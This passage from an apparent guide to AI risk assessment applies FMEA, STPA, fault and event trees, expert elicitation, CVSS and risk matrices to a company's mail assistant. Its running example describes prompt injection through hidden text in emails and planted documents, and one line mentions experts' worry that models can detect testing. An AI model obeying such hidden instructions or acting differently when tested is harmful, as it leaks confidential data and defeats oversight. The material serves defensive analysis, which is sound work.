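*Position* (2024), a paper on vulnerability disclosure and AI security, argues that existing reporting methods are bound to fail for AI, partly because it is hard to get the right organisation to take responsibility for a flaw. The jailbreak exclusions fit that prediction. But "bound to fail" looks too strong, because ten vendors already accept reports of prompt injection.

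### Grouping records by weakness

As the list grows, the team will want to group its records. Grouping them by type of attack can mislead, because two attacks may exploit the same weakness. Alhajjar and colleagues grouped flaws by the part of the system in which they arise. They divided generative AI systems into components, from the training data through the model's internal layers to the interfaces people use, and identified the weaknesses of each, which produced their 31 classes. The most threatening are concentrated in the training data, the context window (the text a model can process at one time) and the systems that retrieve documents.

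In the mail assistant, an email and a planted document that both contain hidden instructions exploit the same weakness, because the model does not reliably separate instructions from material it is supposed to read. A defence against one is therefore worth testing against the other. A planted document that contains only a false price exploits a different weakness, which is that nothing checks who wrote the document, so a defence against hidden instructions would not stop this attack.

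Staff can close the record of an ordinary software vulnerability once they have installed and checked the patch. RAND found that many AI vulnerabilities can be only partly patched, so the record of an injection flaw should stay open and show the current mitigations, the date of the last test and the share of attacks that still succeed. Customers need this information as much as suppliers do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that users are left with more of the security decisions because vendors cannot secure their systems.

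### Finding flaws that attack testing misses

Attack tests are built around someone trying to cause harm. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) takes one component at a time and asks how it could fail, for any reason. The team writes down the component's function, each way it could fail, the cause, the effect on the whole system, and how anyone would notice. Many teams also rate each failure and multiply the ratings into a priority number. For the component that searches the mail assistant's shared folder, the analysis might begin like this:

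| Failure | Cause | Effect | How anyone would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an old price list | Staff leave old copies in the folder | Wrong promise to a customer | The customer complains |
| Returns another client's file | The search ignores who will receive the reply | Confidential detail in a reply | The clerk might recognise it |
| Returns nothing | The index is rebuilding | The model makes up an answer | Probably nobody, because the reply reads normally |
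| Returns a planted document | Anyone can add files | Wrong promise to a customer | The clerk might check the source |

An attack test would probably find the planted document. The other three failures can occur without an attacker, and the made-up answer might go unnoticed for months.

In *AI Hazard Management*, Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023) adapted this kind of analysis to machine learning at Siemens. They cite FMEA as a precedent, but their method is closer to preliminary hazard analysis, which starts from a standard list of hazards. They compiled a list of AI hazards from the literature and classified each by when it arises, which methods suit it, and whether it concerns the software or the whole application. One example is a pedestrian detector that works less well for dark-skinned people. No attacker is involved, and the cause may be biased training data or a poor design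 choice. They drew up the first version of the list around a power-grid application and illustrated the method with the same application, so the case is weak evidence about how many hazards the list would miss elsewhere.

FMEA can miss losses in which every component works as designed. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for these by treating safety as a problem of control. The team lists the losses it wants to prevent and draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive. For each control action, it then asks when the action would be unsafe. In the mail assistant, one such action is the clerk's approval of a draft:

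| Way in which approval can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The clerk is ill, and a reply with a legal deadline waits in the queue |
| Given when it should not be | The screen hides quoted text, and the clerk approves a draft that includes a confidential thread |
| Given at the wrong time | The clerk approves a draft, a new message arrives, and the assistant rewrites the draft before sending it |
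| In force for too long | The clerk approves a whole conversation, and an outsider joins it the next day |

In the third example, the clerk read the draft carefully and the assistant sent the latest version, as its designers intended. The company's estimate that a clerk misses one leak in 20 does not cover this case, because it assumes the approved text is the text that goes out. One remedy is to tie each approval to the exact text and recipients and cancel it if either changes.

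Scenarios found on paper may turn out to be impossible, so testers should try to produce them. The CWE entry on prompt injection similarly advises that design review works best when combined with testing. Checking whether a draft can change after approval, for example, might take an afternoon, and testers would add the result to the list as a new record with its own count of trials.

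## Estimating how often harm will occur and how bad it will be

A good record of a vulnerability gives a success rate, such as 20 leaks in 200 attempts. A manager choosing between options needs to know how many leaks to expect in a year and how much harm each would cause. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) uses the success rate to estimate both by tracing an accident from its first event to its outcome.

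### Event trees and fault trees

A PRA starts with initiating events, which would lead to harm if nothing stopped them. A burst pipe in a reactor is one example. Another is the mail assistant obeying hidden text and drafting a message that would send a confidential thread to an outsider. If 100 malicious messages arrive each year and the assistant obeys one in ten, this happens ten times a year.

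An event tree runs forward from the initiating event and branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. Suppose the company now has three safeguards. The outgoing filter misses one leak in five. A permission check lets the assistant write only to addresses the company already deals with, and misses one leak in ten. The clerk who approves drafts misses one in 20.

| Path through the tree | Calculation | Times a year |
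|---|---|---|
| Filter stops the leak | 10 × 0.8 | 8 |
| Filter misses, permission check stops it | 10 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Filter and check miss, clerk stops it | 10 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95 | 0.19 |
| All three miss | 10 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.01 |

On these figures, the company should expect one leak a century.

A fault tree shows where a branch probability comes from. It starts from an unwanted event and works back to its causes. OR gates join causes where any one is enough, and AND gates join causes that must all occur. Suppose the clerk misses a leak if they don't read the draft (probability 0.03), if the screen hides quoted text (0.01), or if the draft changes after approval (0.1) and the software fails to cancel the approval (0.1). An AND gate joins the last two, giving 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The OR gate at the top then gives the probability of missing a leak as 1 − 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about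 0.05.

Engineers call a combination of causes a minimal cut set if the causes are together sufficient and none can be left out. This tree has three minimal cut sets, and the largest is the one in which the clerk doesn't read.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes nuclear analysts using the two kinds of tree together. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first to use both on a large scale, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts.

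### Barriers that fail together

Multiplying the three miss rates is correct only if a leak that gets past one barrier is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Suppose one in 20 attempted leaks comes from a real customer's account that a criminal has taken over. The hidden text contains an instruction for the assistant to send the thread back to that customer. The three barriers can all miss this leak because the message uses ordinary business language, the address is on the permitted list, and the clerk recognises the name.

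| Attempted leaks | Share | Filter misses | Check misses | Clerk misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a hijacked customer account | 5% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| All others | 95% | 16.8% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| Average | | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2% |

Each barrier's average is the same as before, so testing the three separately would give the same scores. But about 2% of attempts now succeed. At ten attempts a year, that makes 0.2 leaks a year, or one every five years, which is 20 times the earlier estimate. The monthly rate is 0.017, above the company's limit of 0.01.

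Engineers call this common-cause failure. The event tree can account for it if each branch has a conditional probability, meaning the chance that a barrier fails given that the earlier ones have failed. In this example, the clerk misses about 42% of the leaks that get past both the filter and the permission check, not 5%. To measure that rate, testers have to show the clerk drafts that got past the first two barriers, rather than a random sample of bad drafts.

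Reactor analysts often estimate common-cause failure with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that also disable an identical backup. If each of two pumps fails once in 100 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 demands. With a beta factor of 10%, both fail about once in 900, and adding a third identical pump would barely lower that rate. Two filters built on the same language model are likely to have common-cause failures too.

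### How uncertain the answer is

The inputs are uncertain, so analysts give each one a range and combine the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to get a spread of results.

The leak estimate multiplies five inputs: the number of malicious messages, the share that the assistant obeys, and the three miss rates. If each could be wrong by a factor of three either way, and the errors are unrelated, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 12 either way. The estimate of one leak a century then becomes a range from one in about 1,200 years to one in about nine years.

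That range still excludes the one leak in five years that the hijacked accounts produce, because every draw in the simulation assumes the barriers are independent. A wide range can therefore be falsely reassuring, since it covers errors in the numbers but not in the structure of the tree. To cover both, a team needs to run the calculation with more than one tree.

### From test results to frequencies

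If an attacker makes *n* independent attempts, each with probability *p* of success, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the earlier example of an attacker with 100 attempts, a 1% chance of success per attempt gives about a 63% chance of at least one success.

The same formula gives the highest failure rate that a test with no failures could plausibly miss. If the true rate were 1%, 300 trials would produce no failures about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). A team that sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore rule out only rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. A million similar uses could still include up to 10,000 failures. The upper limit after *n* trials without a failure is roughly 3/*n*, so a claim of less than one failure in a million needs about three million such trials.

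*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) contrasts two ways to interpret a record with no failures. A frequentist might estimate the probability of failure as zero, while a Bayesian starts from a prior belief and arrives at a probability above zero. Someone who began by thinking every failure rate equally likely would, after 300 trials without a failure, expect about one failure in 300. For a harm such as a chatbot prompting self-harm, the paper suggests that an assessor can be cautious by using the upper confidence limit. It also points out that the probability of harm in one interaction is much smaller than the probability of harm at least once in a year. An assessor who doesn't specify which probability is meant can make the same system look safe or dangerous.

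These calculations require independent trials, and prompt tests often aren't independent. Suppose the 300 trials were ten wordings tried 30 times each. If the wording entirely decides the outcome, the team has effectively run only ten trials, and the upper limit is about 26%. Dependence can also make an attacker's repeated tries less useful. If 1% of attackers know a wording that always works and the rest know none that work, the average success rate is 1%, but a random attacker who tries 100 times has a 1% chance of success, instead of the 63% that independent tries would give.

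The trials must also resemble real use. Messages written by the company's own testers may be cruder than a criminal's, and a result from the August model may not apply to the October one. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried about models that can detect testing. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct any of these problems.

### How bad it will be

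Estimates of harm often rest on weaker data than estimates of frequency. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) sorts estimation methods into four tiers. Analysts use direct measurements if an authoritative source has them, proxy measures if not, and a range from experts if neither is available. In the fourth tier, they give no estimate because experts cannot agree or the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

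Leaving out a number that nobody can support is sensible, but the cut-off seems too strict for some decisions. If a leak might cost between $100 and $20,000 and the company can easily absorb $20,000, it can act on that range even though the range is too wide to pass the test.

Estimates of the cost of cybercrime depend heavily on the data used. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) start from an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That figure combines surveys of victims in the UK and the US with global spending on security. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound. The global estimate is about 30 times larger, partly because many victims don't report their losses and partly because it includes spending on security.

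*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives an illustrative calculation of a single platform's expected liability, which comes to about $10,000 a year. The calculation multiplies about three million queries a year by three fractions (1%, 1% and 0.1%) and by a final factor of about 32,000. If one of the fractions is ten times too low, the expected liability is about $100,000 a year.

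Averages are particularly unreliable when rare events cause much of the damage. An expert who is asked what a typical leak costs will probably not think of the million-dollar leak, which made up a fifth of the mail assistant's expected loss in the first table. The team should ask experts about the worst cases separately.

### Expert judgement and updating

When data are missing, analysts ask experts for estimates, and how they ask affects the answers. Structured elicitation is a set of procedures for reducing bias in those estimates. The US nuclear regulator uses it for power plants, and *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites this as a precedent for AI, where there is little historical data.

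*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first works alone, giving a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then see each other's figures and reasons and discuss them with a facilitator. Afterwards they estimate again in private, so that nobody feels pressure to agree with the most outspoken person.

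Collecting estimates from experts is slow. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 estimates for a single attack scenario. Someone also has to check the answers. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same figure for every level of AI capability.

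Experts also need to mean the same thing by their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts for the probability of each level of harm over five years. It defined the levels with descriptions of physical harm, infrastructure damage, financial loss and intangible harm, which should make one person's "severe" comparable with another's.

Bayesian updating combines such judgements with later tests. Suppose experts think the clerk misses one leak in 20, and are about as confident as if they had watched the clerk check 20 drafts containing leaks and miss one. Testers then plant 40 leaks and the clerk misses six. The updated estimate is (1 + 6) / (20 + 40), or about 12%. At that rate, the clerk's approval would no longer keep the assistant within the company's limit, which allowed the clerk to miss nearly one leak in ten.

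The estimate depends on how firmly the experts held their view. If they had been as confident as someone who had watched 200 drafts and seen ten misses, the same test would have moved the estimate only to 16 in 240, or about 7%. Analysts should therefore record the weight of the prior before the test, so that a manager who dislikes the result cannot decide afterwards that the experts were very sure.

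### How researchers have applied PRA to AI

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) works well for machines that engineers can divide into parts with known failure rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that a neural network can't be divided in this way, and that an AI system may fail in ways that its designers did not anticipate. The paper compares assessing such a system to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

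The revised method differs from the original in three ways. Assessors look for hazards by going through the system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting and areas of impact, instead of its components. They trace each path to harm forward from the system and backward from the damage. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the assumptions behind each band.

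When nobody has data, bands are less misleading than a figure like 0.0137, but they hide differences smaller than the band. A clerk who misses one leak in 20 and a clerk who misses one in 10 could easily fall into the same band, although that difference nearly decided the company's choice.

Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model estimates yearly harm by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The researchers first estimated these four quantities without useful AI, then estimated how AI would change them, using scores on two hacking benchmarks to measure AI capability.

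Their ransomware model concerns criminal groups of about ten people who attack companies with 75 to 250 employees:

| Input without AI | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |

The most likely values give 2,000 attempts a year and, at a success rate of about 10%, 200 successful attacks. Multiplying the low values gives 75 attempts, and multiplying the high values gives 20,000. Both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but even if they vary independently, the top of the 90% range for attempts is roughly 60 times the bottom. Estimating the damage and the effect of AI would add more uncertainty.

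Murray and colleagues estimated the number of groups from a series of rough proportions, starting with 700 criminal affiliates. They assumed that 200 were groups of the right kind, that 40% of those attacked companies of this size, that 40% of the remaining groups both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those broke in through a software flaw. This leaves about ten groups. Because the proportions are published, critics can dispute each one separately, which is hard to do with a rating of "high".

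In the models, the AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage for seven of the nine scenarios and decreased it for the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to how they obtained the figures. Human experts had estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, and a language model playing five expert roles estimated it for the rest. For the espionage and ransomware scenarios, the language model often gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which cut off the long upper tail and lowered the average.

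In the one scenario that both the humans and the language model estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When each set of estimates was multiplied together, the resulting figures for the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues seem right to advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

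Anterola and colleagues used a similar formula to estimate how much extra harm an AI company's safety thresholds imply. The $500 billion baseline has outside support, but they assumed the attack volumes, success rates and effects of different release conditions for illustration. They did not account for correlation between the stages of an attack. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to support any numerical estimate and used the model to list the missing evidence.

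Jackson and colleagues consider the treatment of correlation a weakness of most current risk models. They think it is rarely justified to assume that inputs are independent, because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. But modelling the correlations takes a lot of work, since five inputs have ten pairs that might be correlated and ten inputs have 45. They also note that nobody can yet check these risk models against outcomes, because the catastrophes they describe haven't happened. Evidence on how well PRA predicts has to come from older industries.

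### The record: shuttles and reactors

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lowest from management. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

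Flight experience had never supported the low figure. After 24 flights without a loss, the upper limit on the probability of loss per flight is about 12% at 95% confidence. An available count of earlier rocket flights showed 121 failures in nearly 2,900, or about 1 in 25.

NASA used PRA much more after the accident. A full assessment in 1995 put the risk at one loss in somewhat more than 100 flights. Around 2011, as the programme was ending, NASA applied its latest model to the shuttle's whole history and estimated a risk of about 1 in 10 per flight early on, falling to about 1 in 90 by the end. If the early figure is right, NASA had only about an 8% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss.

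The programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The retrospective estimate fits that rate well, but it is weak evidence that PRA can predict failures because the analysts already knew about both accidents. Structured analysis still came much closer to the actual rate than management did, though even a careful analysis can greatly underestimate the risk of a new system.

For reactors, a prediction exists from before the accidents. The Reactor Safety Study estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the study's rate would imply about one. There have been three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi, and they destroyed or badly damaged five cores. (Some early plants also had smaller accidents in which fuel melted.)

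Whether that refutes the estimate depends on whether one counts core melts or accidents. If the true rate were one in 20,000, the probability of five or more independent core melts would be about 0.4%, while the probability of three or more accidents would be about 8%, which is unlikely but plausible. The counts differ because one tsunami disabled the cooling of three reactors at Fukushima, so common-cause failure affects even how the forecast is scored. The study also covered two American plants, and Chernobyl had a very different design. The United States has had one such accident in about 5,000 reactor-years, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 900 to one in 200,000.

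The record therefore suggests that the 1975 figure was too low for the world's reactors, but it does not show by how much. A 1978 review for the NRC had already concluded that the study greatly understated its uncertainty.

### What the estimates are good for

Defenders of PRA reply that it is mainly useful for comparing options and finding weak points, where the absolute number matters less. The Reactor Safety Study is a good example. It found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. Four years later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a minor fault and a valve that stuck open, and operators made it worse by cutting back the cooling water.

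In 1990, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck calculated that about 15% of the heat-shield tiles on NASA's space shuttle accounted for about 85% of the risk from tile failure. They also identified insulation falling from the tank and boosters as a source of damage. In 2003, foam from the tank broke a panel on Columbia's wing, and the shuttle was lost on re-entry. The panel was not a tile, so the study didn't predict the accident, but it had identified the right kind of hazard.

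Jackson and colleagues make the same argument about AI. Two models may give very different estimates of annual damage and still show the same intervention helping most. This holds when the error affects every option equally. If the company has underestimated the number of malicious messages by a factor of ten, that error doesn't change which of two filters is better.

Other errors also change the ranking. If the barriers are independent, halving the miss rate of the filter, the permission check or the clerk halves the leaks, so the company should improve whichever is cheapest. If the model includes hijacked accounts, almost all the leaks come through them, and improving the filter only on other messages prevents very few leaks. The team can trust a ranking if it stays the same when they change both the structure of the tree and the numbers in it.

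### Attackers who adapt

Attackers look for ways around a filter, which changes the mix of attempts behind a frequency estimate. The estimate of 0.2 leaks a year assumed that one attempt in 20 came from a hijacked account. If attackers notice that these attempts succeed and use hijacked accounts for half of their attempts, the rate rises to two leaks a year. Repeating the same tests would not reveal this increase, because no barrier has become weaker.

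Murray and colleagues describe such shifts in ransomware, where the Cl0p group was known for both encrypting and stealing data but now increasingly only steals it. Because of these shifts, they expect to keep revising, retiring and replacing their models. More elaborate models can simulate how attackers and defenders respond to each other, but they need even more inputs that nobody has measured. For published software flaws, statistical forecasts such as the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) can use new data to track attackers' behaviour. The company has no equivalent for its assistant unless it logs attempted attacks itself.

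A practical alternative is to calculate the frequency twice, once with the mix of attacks seen so far and once assuming that every attacker uses the best method testers have found. For the mail assistant, this gives 0.2 and four leaks a year. The lower figure holds only until more attackers learn the best method. Requiring the clerk to phone the customer before sending any confidential thread would reduce both figures, but a filter trained on last year's messages might reduce only the lower one.

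## Ranking with severity scores and risk matrices

Estimating how often one kind of leak would occur took five inputs, three barriers and two assumptions about attackers. A company with 200 open records can't repeat that work for each one, so most teams rank their records with a quicker tool and make full estimates only for the highest-ranked ones. The common tools are the CVSS score, the risk matrix and the risk priority number.

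### The CVSS score

CVSS belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security incident response teams. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for version 4.0, defines four groups of metrics. Base metrics describe the flaw itself, and the supplier usually fills them in. Threat metrics record whether anyone has published or used an exploit. Environmental metrics describe the customer's system, including its safeguards. Supplemental metrics add context but never change the score.

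A rater works through eleven base metrics. For the leak recorded as MA-014, in which hidden text in an email makes the assistant draft a message to an outsider, the answers might be:

| Base metric | What the rater decides | Answer for MA-014 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker has to get | Network, because anyone can send an email |
| Attack complexity | Whether the attacker has to defeat built-in defences | Low, unless the model's training against injection counts as a defence |
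| Attack requirements | Whether success depends on conditions in the system that the attacker doesn't fully control | Arguably yes, because the attack works one time in ten |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None |
| User interaction | Whether anyone else has to take part | None |
| Impact on the vulnerable system (three metrics) | Loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability | High for confidentiality, if the mailboxes count as part of the assistant |
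| Impact on other systems (three metrics) | The same losses elsewhere | High for confidentiality, if they don't |

"Attack requirements" is the closest thing to a success rate, but it has only two values, so an attack that works one time in ten would get the same value as one that works one time in a thousand.

Version 4.0 uses expert judgements, rather than a simple formula, to turn the answers into a score. The base, threat and environmental metrics allow about 15 million combinations, and the scale from 0.0 to 10.0 has 101 values. According to its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), FIRST sorted the combinations into 270 sets and asked experts which of two sets was more severe. It then ranked the sets with Elo, a method used to rank chess players from their game results. Five members of a committee of more than 30 marked where low, medium, high and critical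 should begin, and FIRST averaged their choices. Finally, it grouped neighbouring sets to fit the available scores and added small adjustments so that changing any answer changes the score.

A version 4.0 score therefore summarises expert opinion about which flaws look worse. A flaw that scores 9.0 ranks above one that scores 4.5, but the method gives no basis for calling it twice as bad.

*GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026) reports that version 3 was still the most widely used. Version 3 does use a formula, which *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) gives in full. For a flaw whose effects stay within one system, exploitability is 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI, where the factors are attack vector, attack complexity, privileges required and user interaction. Impact is 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 −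 I)(1 − A)], where C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. With the standard's weights, MA-014 has an exploitability of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89 and an impact of 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. Their sum, rounded up, gives a score of 7.5, which is rated "high" because that rating starts at 7.0.

FIRST tells users that the base score measures severity and that they should not use it alone to assess risk. MA-014 scores 7.5 regardless of how many malicious messages arrive each year or whether the company has an outgoing filter. FIRST considers the score much closer to risk once a customer fills in the threat and environmental metrics, but even that score leaves out money lost, lives threatened and the number of customers affected.

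Many CVSS users do not adjust the base score. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 people who rate vulnerabilities with CVSS. Of these, 59% used it to set priorities, but only 55% used either of the optional scores that adjust the base score.

Base scores also produce many ties. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) used base scores to pick the top 5% of about 38,000 CVEs published in 2025. They had to fill 1,678 of the 1,919 places from flaws tied at 9.8, so publication date decided most of the list.

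### The risk matrix

To use a risk matrix, the team places each risk in a grid, with likelihood on one axis and consequence on the other, and reads the rating from the cell. Pickering's *Risk matrices* lists the uses of a matrix: expressing the level of a risk, ranking risks, justifying a proposal, and showing that a control has worked.

Tony Cox, a risk analyst, set out the main objections in a 2008 article, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* The simplest case is a grid with two rows and two columns. Probability runs from 0 to 1, consequence runs from 0 to 1 (the worst loss considered), and both axes divide at 0.5. A risk is high if both values are above 0.5, low if both are below, and medium otherwise. Here are five risks:

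| Probability | Consequence | Expected loss (product) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.090 | Medium |

The third risk has four times the expected loss of the first, but a lower rating. Both risks rated low have a larger expected loss than any of the three rated medium.

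This happens because likelihood and consequence are negatively related, and in each row they add up to 0.75. When two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are equal. The largest risks therefore have two middling values, and this matrix rates them low. Medium risks have one large value and one small one. With a sum of 0.75, every low risk exceeds 0.125 and every medium risk is below it. A manager who used the matrix to decide whether a low or a medium risk was larger would always be wrong, which is worse than tossing a coin.

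The same grid works well if likelihood and consequence rise together. When the two values are equal, every risk is rated either low or high, and every risk rated high is larger than every risk rated low. Wolters Kluwer quotes Cox as saying that matrices can be very useful when the relation is positive, but that negative relations may be common in practice. They seem common for AI assistants too, because small mishaps happen often and disasters rarely. In the first table of the mail assistant's losses, the probabilities fall as the losses rise. Suppose the company counts a probability of 5% a month or more as likely and a loss of $100,000 or more as large. The leak of one confidential thread (2%, $50,000) is then the only one of the five risks rated low, although all have the same expected loss. If its probability doubled, it would have twice the expected loss of any other risk and still be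 the only one rated low.

Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through Cox's proof, points out that ranking errors can occur even when probability and consequence are independent and evenly spread. In that case, the two-by-two grid reliably orders only one in eight random pairs of risks, those with one risk rated high and the other low. In every other pair, the risks have equal ratings or fall in cells whose ranges of expected loss overlap.

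Cox assumes that expected loss gives the correct ranking, so Kaplan and Garrick's objection to that measure applies here too. Their objection could justify ranking the last of the five rated risks above the third, but it would hardly justify ranking the first above the third, because the first is a frequent nuisance.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu built a matrix for infections from tainted blood, where the frequency and severity of harm are negatively related, and compared its ratings with recorded experience. They found the problem that theory predicts, but its practical extent was limited in this case. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them. Their result shows that the error can be small, but one case is not enough to show that it usually is.

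### The risk priority number

The risk priority number comes from failure modes and effects analysis, where it helps a team decide which failures to work on first. The team rates severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the ratings. A 10 for detection means that people would almost certainly miss the failure. Three of the failures already listed for the component that searches the shared folder might look like this:

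| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns another client's file | 8 | 3 | 5 | 120 |
| Returns an old price list | 4 | 6 | 5 | 120 |
| Returns nothing, and the model makes up an answer | 4 | 3 | 10 | 120 |

The company would probably not treat these three failures as equally urgent. The first is a breach of confidence, the second is a recurring annoyance, and the third could continue for months before anyone noticed. The 1,000 possible sets of ratings have only 120 different products, so dissimilar failures often get the same score.

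Multiplying the ratings can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. The ratings are ordinal, so an 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose a severity of 9 stands for a loss of $1,000,000 and a 4 for $5,000, while an occurrence of 2 means once in ten years and a 5 means four times a year. With detection at 5 for both, a rare, severe failure scores 9 × 2 × 5 = 90 and a frequent, minor one scores 4 × 5 × 5 = 100. The expected losses are $100,000 a year for the severe failure and $20,000 for the minor one, so a team following the scores would start with the smaller risk.

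A team that measures progress by the product also has a reason to argue for lowering its smallest rating. For the misdirected client file, lowering occurrence from 3 to 2 cuts the product from 120 to 80, while lowering severity from 8 to 7 cuts it only to 105. The larger drop results from the scale and may be unrelated to how much harm the change prevents.

### How consistently people rate and read

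These calculations assume that two people would rate the same flaw alike. Wunder and colleagues tested this for CVSS version 3.1 in the winter of 2020–21. They randomly assigned their 196 participants, who had used CVSS for an average of 6.5 years, to one of two groups. Each person rated four published flaws in random order. They focused on three metrics that experienced raters had called troublesome.

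Participants disagreed about how to rate a flaw that let an attacker store malicious code on a web page, where it ran when someone visited. The official examples count the visit as a "user interaction", and 58% of participants did too. Their agreement was 0.02 on Finn's coefficient, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also disagreed about scope, a metric that records whether a flaw affects anything beyond the vulnerable component. For every flaw on which the researchers compared scope ratings, about 60% of participants answered no and 40% yes.

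The mail assistant's leak depends on the same two questions. The version 3.1 formula gives it four possible scores:

| | Mailboxes are part of the assistant | Mailboxes are a separate system |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else has to act | 7.5 (high) | 8.6 (high) |
| The clerk's approval counts as user interaction | 6.5 (medium) | 7.4 (high) |

If the company's rule is to deal with everything scored above 7.0, whether it deals with MA-014 could depend on who rated it. OWASP's AIVSS, a scale for AI agents, starts from a CVSS score, so the same disagreement would affect AIVSS scores.

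People also rate the same flaw differently at different times. Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of their original flaws again, mixed with two new ones. Wunder and colleagues report that 68% of them changed the severity rating of at least one of the two. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed severity level, 27 up and 24 down. Since increases and decreases nearly balanced, most of the change looks like noise.

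Years of CVSS experience did not affect how often participants gave the officially correct answer. Participants who consulted the documentation while rating did better, but about 30% had never read it. One participant described choosing "physical" as the attack vector to force a low score.

These results probably overstate the disagreement in ordinary work. Wunder and colleagues chose metrics known to cause arguments, and their participants worked from short descriptions without colleagues to consult. But in an earlier survey by Holm and Afridi, which had 384 participants and mostly used randomly selected flaws, 38% of ratings differed in severity from those in the US government's vulnerability database. Version 4.0 has since replaced scope with separate impact metrics and split user interaction into passive and active forms, listing the stored-code attack as passive. Both changes address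 the right questions, but the study can't show whether raters now agree more.

Matrices have a similar problem because their labels can be defined in different ways. Wolters Kluwer compares two definitions of "improbable". One is "virtually improbable and unrealistic", and the other requires a rare combination of factors. A leak that needs both a hijacked account and an inattentive clerk fits only the second.

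Readers can misunderstand a matrix even when the ratings are sound. *How People Understand Risk Matrices, and How Matrix Design Can Improve Their Use* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2022) reports two randomised online experiments that showed the same kind of risk information in different formats to a total of 2,699 participants. A matrix was not always better than plain text. When the scales were geometric, with each step multiplying the one before, labels that showed this helped people understand the matrix. The design changes did not alter participants' preference for reducing a risk's impact over reducing its likelihood, so a clearer matrix may not lead to different decisions.

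### When a coarse ranking is good enough

Defenders of these tools say they are fast. Participants in the CVSS survey took a median of five minutes to rate a flaw, and most found the system useful even though they knew that scores differ between raters. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, considers matrices very effective for getting timely results in a workshop and displaying complex information concisely. He accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings.

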